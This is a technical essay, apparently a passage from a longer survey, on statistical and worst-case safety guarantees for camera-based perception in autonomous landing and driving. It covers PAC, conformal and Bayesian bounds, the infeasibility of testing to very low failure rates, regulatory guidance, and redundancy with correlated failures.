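A Bayesian assessor treats the unknown rate p as uncertain. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses their beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the data. The claim is a degree of belief c:

P( p ≤ ε | prior, D ) = c

Suppose engineers record 688 landings, all of which stay inside an envelope fixed in advance. PAC, Bayesian and conformal methods then give similar numbers but support different claims. The PAC claim is that at most 1% of landings leave the envelope, with 99.9% confidence. A Bayesian who started by treating every exit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely is now 99.9% sure that the rate is at most 1%, and gives the next landing a 99.86% chance of staying inside. If the engineers instead use the largest error in the 688 landings as a conformal envelope,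 the corresponding figure for the next landing is 99.85%.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Every run from the approved starting states is safe | Every sensor reading lies in the input model | How often readings fall outside the model, and what happens then |
| PAC | At most a share ε of runs is unsafe, except after an unlucky sample, which has probability at most β | Recorded runs are independent draws from the distribution met in operation | Which runs are unsafe |
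| Conformal | A fresh calibration followed by one new run ends safely with probability at least 1 − ε | Recorded runs and the new run are exchangeable | The rate for the one calibration that the engineers installed |
| Bayesian | A person with this prior and these data should believe to degree c that the rate is at most ε | The prior, and a probability model of how failures occur | Whether the prior was justified |

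All four also need a correct description of the dynamics and the controller, unless a test scores whole runs of the real vehicle as safe or unsafe, because such a test already includes the vehicle's actual dynamics.

### How people misread them

In the PAC example, 99.9% is the confidence in the method, not the probability that a landing is safe. Up to one landing in a hundred may be unsafe even if the claim is true.

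The 95% confidence level is also not the probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Suppose a regulator accepts any perception module that completes 299 runs without a failure, which supports a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. Of the modules that manufacturers submit, 1% never fail and 99% fail in slightly more than 1% of runs. About 5% of the bad modules pass by luck, and they make up about 83% of the modules that pass, even though the test has the stated confidence. To calculate the 83%, the regulator has to know what was submitted, which is the information a Bayesian puts into the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, write that the classical and Bayesian notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both.

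Engineers can easily misuse a conformal claim by reporting only the proofs that succeed. The small car's proof needs an envelope of at most 0.9 m. Suppose the car's perception error exceeds 0.9 m at some point in 5% of drives, and the engineers set the envelope to the largest error from 99 drives. About one calibration in 160 gives an envelope narrow enough for the proof. The true violation rate is then at least 5%, so the conformal limit of 1% is false for every successful proof. The 1% limit is still correct on average over all calibrations, most of which give a wider envelope and no proof. With 688 drives, a PAC guarantee limits the probability of getting both a successful proof and a violation rate above 1% to 0.1%.

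The usual mistake with a worst-case claim is to treat a proof about a model as a proof about the vehicle. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that proofs concern a formal description of a product and its environment "rather than … the product itself in the real world". Structural engineers cover the same gap with a design margin. If a bridge can carry three times the expected load, small mistakes in the load model do no harm. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, because there may be no quantity corresponding to load. An engineer can add a margin by widening an error envelope by half, but a condition missing from the input model can produce an error of any size.

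They also consider giving the proof a probability of being wrong. They observe that even if someone knew a proof was wrong, the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high.

### This landing, now, into the sun

Suppose a pilot on approach, with the sun low over the runway, is deciding whether to let the camera system land the aircraft. The worst-case claim supports a direct answer if the input model includes this sun altitude and the aircraft is in an approved starting state. The pilot can check both conditions, at least roughly, but those checks don't show whether the images through this windscreen, on this evening, lie inside the model.

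A PAC claim is about landings in general, and the pilot can place this evening's landing in many groups. Suppose the records contain 1,000 landings, of which ten left the envelope. Twenty were into a low sun, and eight of those left the envelope. Five of the twenty were also on a wet runway, and four of those left it. If this evening's landing is into a low sun on a wet runway, the observed violation rate is 1% among all landings, 40% among low-sun landings, and 80% among low-sun landings on a wet runway.

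Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Smaller groups provide less data, even though choosing the narrowest group seems sensible. The 95% confidence intervals for the three rates widen from 0.5–1.8% to 19–64% and then to 28–99.5%. If the pilot adds the airport, the date and the age of the windscreen, the group contains only this landing, for which there are no data.

Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most interpretations of probability face some version of this difficulty, not only the frequency interpretation. They include Bayesian ones that put substantial constraints on what a person may believe. A Bayesian can give a degree of belief about this landing, but has to decide how much weight the 980 landings without a low sun deserve. Hájek concludes that the basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing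 given another. On his view, the 1% and the 80% are probabilities given different conditions, so both can be correct, and the pilot has to choose which one to act on.

The conditions therefore belong in the engineers' claim. "At most 1% of landings" and "at most 1% of landings with the sun below 10°" are both reasonable claims, but only the second is much use to this pilot. It requires its own 688 low-sun landings, and the limits proved by Barber and colleagues mean that engineers cannot keep subdividing down to the individual landing by sampling alone.

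### A fleet over a year

A PAC claim is naturally suited to a large number of landings, such as the 365,000 a year made by an airline whose 100 aircraft each land ten times a day. With a limit of 1%, the airline can expect at most 3,650 landings a year to leave the envelope. This expectation holds even if the landings are related, but the actual number may vary widely from year to year, because one week of unusual haze affects every aircraft in the region. A limit of 1% is far too high for a system whose failures kill people.

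The conformal claim suits the airline less well, because all its aircraft share one calibration, which may be unlucky. With 99 calibration landings, about 5% of calibrations have a violation rate above 3%, which for this airline means more than 10,950 violations a year.

The worst-case claim is that no landing will be unsafe as long as every image lies in the model. The theorem gives no protection on a landing that includes an image from outside the model, and a fleet is much more likely to have such a landing than a single aircraft is. If one landing in 100,000 includes such an image, a single aircraft will probably go decades without one, but the fleet has a 97% chance of at least one in a year.

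### An attacker who chooses the input

An attacker who paints false lines on a runway changes the distribution of images, so the system no longer faces the distribution that was sampled. A PAC bound of one in a million then gives no more protection than a bound of one in ten, because the attacker needs to find only one image on which the system fails. A Bayesian estimate based only on ordinary landings likewise applies only to ordinary landings.

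The worst-case claim holds for every image in the model, however it was chosen. It also covers an attacker who watches the aircraft and changes the image at each step, provided each image is in the model for the aircraft's current state. The model must include the attack and still give a small enough error bound, which is difficult. No such model exists for an attack like the repainted lane markings, so none of the four claims applies.

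### A new airport

The runway model of Santa Cruz and Shoukry has edges 40 m apart. If the edges at another airport are 45 m apart, the near edges seen from 1,000 m look just as they would on the old runway from 889 m. A perception module trained on the old runway could therefore place the aircraft 111 m too close. Engineers can see why the old proof doesn't cover the new runway, because the width is written in the model. They can change the number and rerun the verifier to learn whether the system is safe at the new airport before anyone flies there.

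A million landings at one airport count as a single draw from the distribution of airports. If the engineers had chosen airports at random from those in service and tested the system at each, they could make a claim about another airport drawn the same way. If they tested 59 airports and saw no failures, they could claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of airports would produce a failure in such a test. Littlewood and Strigini warned more generally that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference in "stress" between the two.

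### Targets of one in a billion

The claims so far concern rates of 1% or 0.1%, but civil aviation requires far lower ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour, which formally excludes software faults. They show that this limit is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

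Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per trial at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion trials without a failure (ln(20)/10⁻⁹). If each trial is an hour of flight, that is about 342,000 years of flying. The fleet in the example flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime, so the test would need the lifetime flight hours of about 30 such fleets.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. For a program processing ten inputs a second, the requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. A camera system processing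 20 images a second would need half that rate per image.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could fix faults and extrapolate the improvement to show that a program meets the target failure rate. In experimental data from six programs, the failure rate fell roughly exponentially with each repair. For one program, the trend reached the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of running. The corresponding times for the other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected redundancy as a solution, because nobody can test at these levels whether separately written programs fail independently.

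Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The test time depends on how many inputs the system receives in operation and how fast a tester can run each one. A system that receives one input a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, needs only 1.3 years of testing. Flight control is at the other extreme, with ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either lower the reliability requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing.

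Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning, but their result was much the same. For an observer with no prior knowledge, after t₀ hours without failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of 10⁹ hours requires a test of 10⁹ hours. Prior evidence can shorten the test only if it is very strong. An assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours must have believed in that median before the test. They concluded that no method existed for validating such levels in systems that rely on complex software.

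### Objections to these limits

Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini described two groups of opponents. Some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether and think that asking manufacturers for such numbers wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others accept the argument and use it to defend the existing rules. They reason that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, aviation's software guidance was right to allow certification without a demonstration.

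The two authors replied that these groups disagree about which practices give better assurance, which amounts to disagreeing about how often certified systems will fail. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. How low a failure rate an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget.

Very long simulated tests had become feasible since 1993 because computers were cheap. Three billion simulated landings of 50 seconds each would take 4,750 years in real time on one computer, but less than six months on 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that statistical power was no longer always the limit. The remaining doubt was whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result could be trusted. For a camera system, a further doubt is whether simulated images cause the same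 errors as real ones. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in simulation is therefore, like a worst-case proof, a very precise statement about a model of the world.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian claim needs a complete prior, which few assessors can justify. An assessor may have reason to be 90% sure that a system meets its design goal, but no reason to prefer one prior distribution over another that fits that belief. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) in 2011 to address this problem. CBI considers every prior consistent with what the assessor can justify and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives.

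Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g, and wants to claim a less demanding limit p. After n trials without failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / ( θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ )

Under the worst prior, the good systems are exactly at the goal and the bad ones are just above the limit, where testing is least likely to expose them.

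Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the RAND Corporation's classical calculation, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. CBI requires 69 million miles given 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million given 10% prior confidence.

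The saving comes from the prior. In the favourable case, the assessor was 90% sure before any driving, and 69 million miles raised this to 95%. Critics can fairly ask where the 90% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the verification of simpler safety subsystems and the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini had examined the last of these. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and the assessor starts with no other knowledge, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. All eight products must also be similar to the new one, and nobody can measure the similarity required.

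Under this method, no amount of driving can justify a limit lower than the goal g, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the worst prior for one question is not the worst for another. An assessor who borrows the prior from a different calculation may therefore produce an optimistic figure and believe it is cautious.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis of moving a self-driving car to a new city is relevant to the new-airport case. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in city A. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million that were enough for A. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox. It arises because the assessor had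 direct grounds for 90% confidence in city A, but has only weaker grounds for city B, based on a comparison with A.

The assessor may also doubt that failures are independent, since glare or turbulence can make them cluster. Salako and Zhao extended CBI to cover this doubt and found that a long test without failures will eventually lower the assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. In some cases, a test with no failures gives less confidence than a test with a few. This makes sense if a perfect record could come from a system that fails rarely but in long bursts, while a few isolated failures would be evidence against bursts. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed.

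Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study the effect of records that are too coarse. Their example is a monitor that can fail by stopping a car needlessly or by letting it continue into danger. If the log counts failures without giving their type, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log of perception errors that omits their direction could cause a similar problem, because overestimating the distance to an obstacle is more dangerous than underestimating it. Even a detailed log depends on judgement, because when the monitor stops the car, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, often by simulation. Salako and Muhammad's model does not account for errors in the failure labels that result.

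*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses a result by Littlewood and Wright (1997) on testing after a repair. They showed that it is more conservative to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start the test again, though a team might believe that restarting is the cautious choice. Even the assumption that nothing changed may be too optimistic for a retrained network, since retraining can introduce errors that the old network did not make.

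### The best case for each side

The best argument for a statistical bound is that it includes conditions nobody thought of. If one drive in fifty passes a lorry with a mirrored tank, a random sample of 688 drives will almost certainly contain several, and any errors they cause will count against the envelope. The test uses the real camera, network and rounding errors. A regulator can compare the resulting number with the accident rate of human drivers.

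A weakness of a probabilistic bound is that it allows failures of any kind. After 688 clean runs, the engineers may claim that at most 1% of runs are unsafe, but they have no example of an unsafe run to examine. Every unsafe run could involve a child in a dark coat at dusk. The engineers might be able to correct that fault in a week if they knew about it, but a passing test gives them no reason to look. It is hard for them to defend accepting one failure in a hundred to the people concerned when they don't know who will be harmed.

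The worst-case approach requires engineers to list the conditions in an input model, and a failed proof often returns the states and lighting that cause the problem. A proof also covers events too rare for any test. A sequence of images that occurs once in 10¹² landings takes no more effort to cover than a common one, as long as both are in the model. Where testing would require 3 billion trials, only a proof has any prospect of reaching the target.

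Its opponents answer that the proof shifts the doubt to the input model without quantifying it. Suppose the engineers check 3,000 random runs and find no image outside the model. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of runs may still contain one, and the proof guarantees nothing on those runs. To get from 0.1% to 10⁻⁹, the engineers need reasons other than sampling to believe in the model, such as well-tested optics, and it is hard to say how good those reasons are. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Such a record would at least give a starting estimate of how far to trust the next proof.

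### What regulators and standards ask for

Older software standards dealt with very low failure rates largely by prescribing good development practice. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 also highly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that people who rely on IEC 61508 still could not agree what failure rate its recommended practices imply.

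Learned perception weakens the older approach, because a network's behaviour depends on data as well as written requirements. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said the main challenge was guaranteeing that training on sampled data carries over to new data in operation. EASA proposed "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the trained model.

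EASA has since developed this into detailed guidance, and EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists the current documents. Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. Proposed Issue 03, which was published on 3 June 2026 for a ten-week consultation, extends the guidance to more advanced automation, in which people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time. A camera system that lands an aircraft without a pilot ready to take over would probably belong in this category. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by EASA's representative Waller, already lists visual landing among its concrete uses.

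Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI.

The 2026 conference paper calls for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, that the data represent that domain, and that the model generalises and is robust. It also calls for information on whether validation covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the operator will detect data drift. These requirements correspond to premises for both kinds of bound. Representative data and drift monitoring support a statistical claim, while a declared domain and robustness are closer to an input model.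 The paper sets no violation rate or confidence level and does not specify whether the evidence should be a proof or a sample, but the effort has to match the safety risk.

EASA also funded the MLEAP research project, which aimed to obtain "quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation. EASA's slides on the project report that developers often neglect the completeness and representativeness of data, and that few tools exist for checking them. The sampling assumption is therefore weakly supported in practice, whichever formula is used.

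Salako and Muhammad summarise several overlapping standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, addresses shortcomings that can occur when every component works as designed, such as a perception module misjudging a distance. It calls for design, verification and validation measures, and for activities once the vehicle is in use. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts and extends both standards for AI components, with guidance on building a convincing safety argument. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous system's safety claims.

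In this account, the three newer standards provide frameworks for a safety argument but do not prescribe a particular kind of error bound. So a manufacturer could offer a PAC bound for ordinary driving, a worst-case proof for a defined manoeuvre, or both.

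## Safety arguments that combine both kinds of bound

Engineers often use both kinds of bound in one argument. Geng and colleagues, for example, give a worst-case proof that their racing car will not hit the wall as long as its perception errors stay inside an envelope. They then use recorded runs to bound statistically how often the errors leave that envelope. The resulting probability of failure has several terms, and engineers know some of them much better than others.

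### Adding up the ways to fail

A run can be unsafe only if some premise of the proof is false during that run. Suppose the perception error leaves the envelope on at most a share ε of runs, and the models behind the proof are wrong on a share μ of runs, for instance because the road is icier than the modelled dynamics allow. Then

P(unsafe run) ≤ ε + μ

Because ε comes from a sample, this limit holds only with confidence 1 − β. An engineer can add β, the chance of an unrepresentative sample, to get a single probability, ε + β + μ, that covers both the calibration and the next run.

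With 688 recorded runs and no violation of a fixed envelope, ε is 1% and β is 0.1%. μ usually has no number. If the engineers estimate it at 2%, the three terms add up to 3.1%. Ten times as many runs without a violation would reduce ε to 0.1%, but the total would still be 2.2%.

Some mistakes in a model affect every run. For example, the true μ is 100% if the engineers entered the wrong steering ratio, while the correct ratio adds nothing to μ. A figure such as 2% then expresses only the engineers' doubt about whether they entered the right ratio, and it doesn't average out over a fleet. Most studies avoid this problem by stating the model as an assumption and leaving μ out of the sum.

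The sum is also pessimistic, because it counts every run with a violation as an accident. The small lane-keeping car leaves its lane from near the centre only after at least five large errors. Suppose the probability of a large outward error is at most 1% on every image, whatever happened before. The union bound on runs with a violation is useless for 1,000 images, but the probability of five such errors in a row is at most about 10⁻⁷ per run. To use this, the engineer needs a model of how error probabilities propagate through the loop.

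### An interval model of the whole loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, build such a model from data. They divide the possible states into cells and the estimates into bins. For each cell, they collect images, count how often the estimate lands in each bin, and put an exact binomial confidence interval around each bin's share of the estimates.

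These intervals go into an interval Markov decision process, a model that moves step by step between a finite number of states. The process specifies a range for each probability and can allow several next states without assigning them probabilities. For example, a car in a given cell with a given estimate might reach any of three neighbouring cells, depending on where in the cell it started. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success over all permitted moves and all probabilities within the ranges. The analysis is therefore worst-case about everything except the random draw of each perception error.

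If ε is the calculated limit on the probability of an unsafe run, and β the chance that some interval misses the true probability, the result is a nested guarantee:

P over data ( P over runs ( the run is safe ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − β

This has the same form as a PAC claim, but a run may contain large errors and still count as safe.

In the first case study, an agent in a square of 12 × 12 units must come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting a barricade. It knows its own position but sees the waypoint through random noise. Peper and colleagues use 576 cells with 200 estimates in each. At 95% confidence, the probability of success is at least 69% from the far corner and at least 84% from the closest of the ten starting points.

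The real agent does much better, succeeding every time in four test sets from the original environment. For each set, the 99% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower limit of 99.47%. The model is less precise because it allows many moves that the agent never makes. It allowed every move in the recorded runs, but the sets of real and modelled moves overlapped by only about a fifth.

Cell size strongly affects the guarantee, which rose in a separate test from 3.6% with one-unit cells to 99.98% with half-unit cells. The main experiment also used half-unit cells and the same confidence but gave guarantees of 69% to 84%. Peper and colleagues do not explain the difference.

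The second case study is Mountain Car, with noise added to the images. The model has 1,008 cells, each with 100 images, and 11 bins for perception error. Peper and colleagues report a 99.91% guarantee of reaching the goal from two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the goal and moving near its top speed, so it arrives in about four steps. These results don't cover the hard part of the task, in which the car has to build up speed between the hills.

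### Whether the confidence covers every state

The nested guarantee requires every interval in every cell to be correct at once, but the published algorithm divides β only by the number of estimate bins. This gives 95% confidence for each cell separately, so up to 50 of Mountain Car's 1,008 cells could on average have a wrong interval. The theorem is valid because it assumes joint confidence across cells, but the algorithm does not provide that confidence.

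Dividing β by the number of cells as well fixes this. If all 100 images in a cell fall into the same bin, the algorithm gives a lower limit of 94.1% for that bin's probability, and the joint version gives 87.8%. Bringing the joint limit back to 94.1% would take about 214 images per cell, roughly twice as many. Even without this correction, the true number of wrong cells is probably well below 50, because exact binomial intervals are usually wider than necessary.

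A second gap, which matters more for rare errors, is that the algorithm computes intervals only for bins that occur in the cell's data. A large error that affects 1% of images has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the software treats a missing interval as a probability of zero, the model checker leaves that error out of its analysis of the cell. At the confidence the algorithm uses, an error that is absent from 100 images could still have a probability of up to 5.9%.

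The worst-case part also has a gap. The algorithm finds where the vehicle can go from a cell by applying the controller and the dynamics only at the cell's corners, which is enough if the result changes steadily across the cell. But Mountain Car's controller is a network that chooses between three pushes, and it may choose a different push in the middle of a cell than at any corner.

The model also treats perception errors as independent, given the cell. This assumption holds for Mountain Car because Peper and colleagues add independent noise to every image. On a road, glare that lasts for 20 images would make the errors dependent, so the product of five small probabilities would no longer be the probability that all five errors occur.

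### Testing the model in a new environment

Peper and colleagues, unusually, try to quantify the doubt about the model. They collect new data in the environment where the system will operate and test whether the old intervals still contain the true probabilities.

For each cell, this Bayesian step starts from a prior that treats every combination of bin probabilities as equally likely and updates it with the new counts. It then draws many combinations from the updated distribution and records the share that lies inside the old intervals. A share of 80% means an assessor with this prior should be 80% sure the old model covers that cell in the new environment.

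If γ is the assessor's remaining doubt about the whole model, the assessor can claim with belief 1 − γ that a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. In the paper's formal theorem, the outer probability is over validation data, but γ comes from one data set and a prior, so 1 − γ is better read as a degree of belief.

In the waypoint study, four data sets from the original environment scored between 65% and 78%. Ten shifted environments all scored zero, and the agent's success rate in them ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%. Any threshold between zero and 65% would therefore separate the two groups. But the test was easy, because even the smallest of these shifts moved the apparent waypoint by 2.45 units, more than the radius of the target. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments lay outside the model, but an engineer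 would most need help with such shifts.

Combining guarantees also makes the final bound more conservative. In this test, the model's guaranteed success rate was 58%. Even if the lowest score, 65%, applied to the whole model, an assessor could justify a lower bound of only 0.65 × 0.58, or 38%, on the probability of success, even though the agent succeeded every time.

Each score is a median over the cells, so it doesn't apply to the whole model. The median can be 78% even if nearly half of the cells score zero. If those are the cells next to the barricade, the safety guarantee has no support where it matters most. Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest score instead, but rejected it because a cell with few new data points scores badly even if nothing has changed there.

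Even the lowest score would be too optimistic, since the theorem requires every cell to be covered at once. The method treats cells independently, so the joint belief is the product of their scores. For a joint belief of 95% over 576 cells, each cell needs a score of about 99.99%. If every cell scored 78%, the product would be around 10⁻⁶². The median is reasonable for detecting large changes in the environment, but not as the value of 1 − γ in the guarantee. Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating validation on the states that contribute most to the verified probability, which would leave fewer cells to cover and make a high joint belief easier to reach.

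### Variation within a cell

In an earlier method, the confidence does hold jointly. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to emergency braking, where the car brakes only if a detector reports an obstacle. The paper divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a binomial interval for the probability of detection in each one. If a total β of 5% is split equally among 20 bins, each interval gets 0.25%, so by the union bound all 20 are correct with 95% confidence.

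Cleaveland and colleagues also allow for variation within a bin. In their synthetic test, the probability of detection at distance d is 1/(1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))), which is 62% at 30 m and 38% at 40 m, and averages 50% over the bin between them. With enough data, the binomial interval narrows towards 50%, which is too low at 30 m and too high at 40 m. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression, measure how much it changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on each side. Here the change is 24 percentage points, so the interval becomes roughly 26% to 74%.

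The guarantee then depends on the assumption that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true probability does. Samples can't establish this, just as they couldn't establish the Lipschitz constant used by Dean, Matni and colleagues. Cleaveland and colleagues state the assumption, report that it largely held in their tests, and leave its theoretical analysis to later work.

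They tested the method in the CARLA simulator with the detector YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images for the model from 500 approaches at a constant 6 m/s. In 500 further runs with the braking system on, starting at 20 m/s from 50 m away, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The range calculated from the model contained this interval for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, it did so only for narrow bins, and a method that treated the observed detection rates as exact never did.

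This is good evidence for widening the intervals, but the 181,000 images are not independent, because each approach supplies about 362 of them. The binomial formula treats each image as an independent draw, so the stated confidence is too high. The extra width of the intervals may be masking this.

| | Peper and colleagues | Cleaveland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence covers all cells jointly | No | Yes |
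| Allows for variation within a cell | No | Yes, if the fitted curve varies enough |
| Tests the model in a new environment | Yes | No |

Nothing prevents an engineer from combining the strengths of the two methods, but the combination needs more data and gives wider intervals.

### Driving rules and redundant sensors

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) separates the worst-case and probabilistic parts more sharply. It gives a worst-case proof for its driving rules and treats sensing as a separate problem. One rule defines the safe distance behind another car, assuming that the car in front brakes as hard as possible while the car behind accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately.

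Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the car behind may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking at 4 m/s². The car in front may brake at 8 m/s². The car behind needs 65.4 m to stop and the car in front 25 m, so the safe distance is 40.4 m. The proof of the rule assumes true distances and speeds. If the perception module can overestimate the gap by 2 m, the car behind must keep an estimated gap of 42.4 m. Overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated safe distance 2.6 m too short, in addition to the 2 m error in the gap.

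Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the idea of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) to sensing, but measure an error by its effect on the car's decision. A sensing system is acceptable if, in all but a small share of situations, the action chosen from its estimate is within a stated tolerance of the best action for the true situation. Misjudging the distance to a parked lorry by a metre is acceptable if the car would have driven the same way with the correct distance. They introduce this definition for comfort and handle dangerous sensing errors through redundancy.

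The situations come from recordings of human drivers, because testing a new sensing system on the car's own driving would make development impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any reasonable way of driving has little effect on the distribution of situations, and that simple additions to the data can correct for this effect. That assumption is worth testing, because in the maze experiment by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, an error bound fell well short of its target after the controller changed.

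Redundancy is meant to make very low failure rates testable. If three subsystems each miss an obstacle with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 10⁻⁹. Testing each subsystem takes thousands of samples, while testing the combined system directly would take billions. To achieve the 10⁻⁹ rate, the car must brake whenever any subsystem reports an obstacle, including for every false alarm. If the car follows a majority vote instead, it misses the obstacle whenever at least two subsystems do, which happens with probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

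The calculation is invalid if the subsystems share causes of failure. If each subsystem fails with probability 10⁻³, and 1% of its failures come from a cause that disables all three, the probability that all three fail together is at least 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. That is ten thousand times the 10⁻⁹ calculated by assuming independence, and preventing the other 99% of failures would not lower this minimum.

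The common cause doesn't have to disable all three every time. Suppose fog occurs 1% of the time, and each subsystem fails on 10% of foggy occasions and never otherwise. Each then has an overall failure rate of 10⁻³. Even if they fail independently within the fog, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1³, which is again 10⁻⁵. The safety case in *The missing link* includes a separate claim about the misperception rate under each condition, so this kind of dependence would show up if fog is one of the conditions.

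Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require only that two subsystems with failure rates p₁ and p₂ fail together with probability at most c × p₁ × p₂, for some constant c, which is a weaker assumption than complete independence. In the fog example with two subsystems, c is 100. To reach a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹, each subsystem would then need a failure rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, instead of the 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ needed under independence. But c isn't fixed. If a common cause disables both subsystems at a rate of 10⁻⁵, reducing their separate failure rates only makes c larger.

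Someone also has to measure the dependence. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated*, show how much is at stake. For two subsystems with failure rate p whose failures have correlation r,

P(both fail) ≈ r p + p²

If two subsystems each err with probability 10⁻³, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises the probability that both err together from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. By one estimate, testing a perception system directly against the fatality rate on German roads would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost over a trillion euros. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.01, the test would need 37 billion.

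They also calculate that proving the correlation low enough takes about as many samples as testing the whole system directly. For a target of 10⁻⁶ at their lowest level of confidence, each approach takes roughly 3 million samples. This is because an engineer has to look for joint failures to show that two subsystems rarely fail together, and joint failures are as rare as failures of the whole system.

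Gottschalk and colleagues then measured correlations between the failures of pairs of small image-classification networks. When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for photographs of animals and vehicles. Separate training data lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.66, while different architectures made almost no difference. One training method could remove the average correlation, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, also lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the savings that independence would bring. These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results don't apply directly to cameras, radar and LiDAR, which differ physically.

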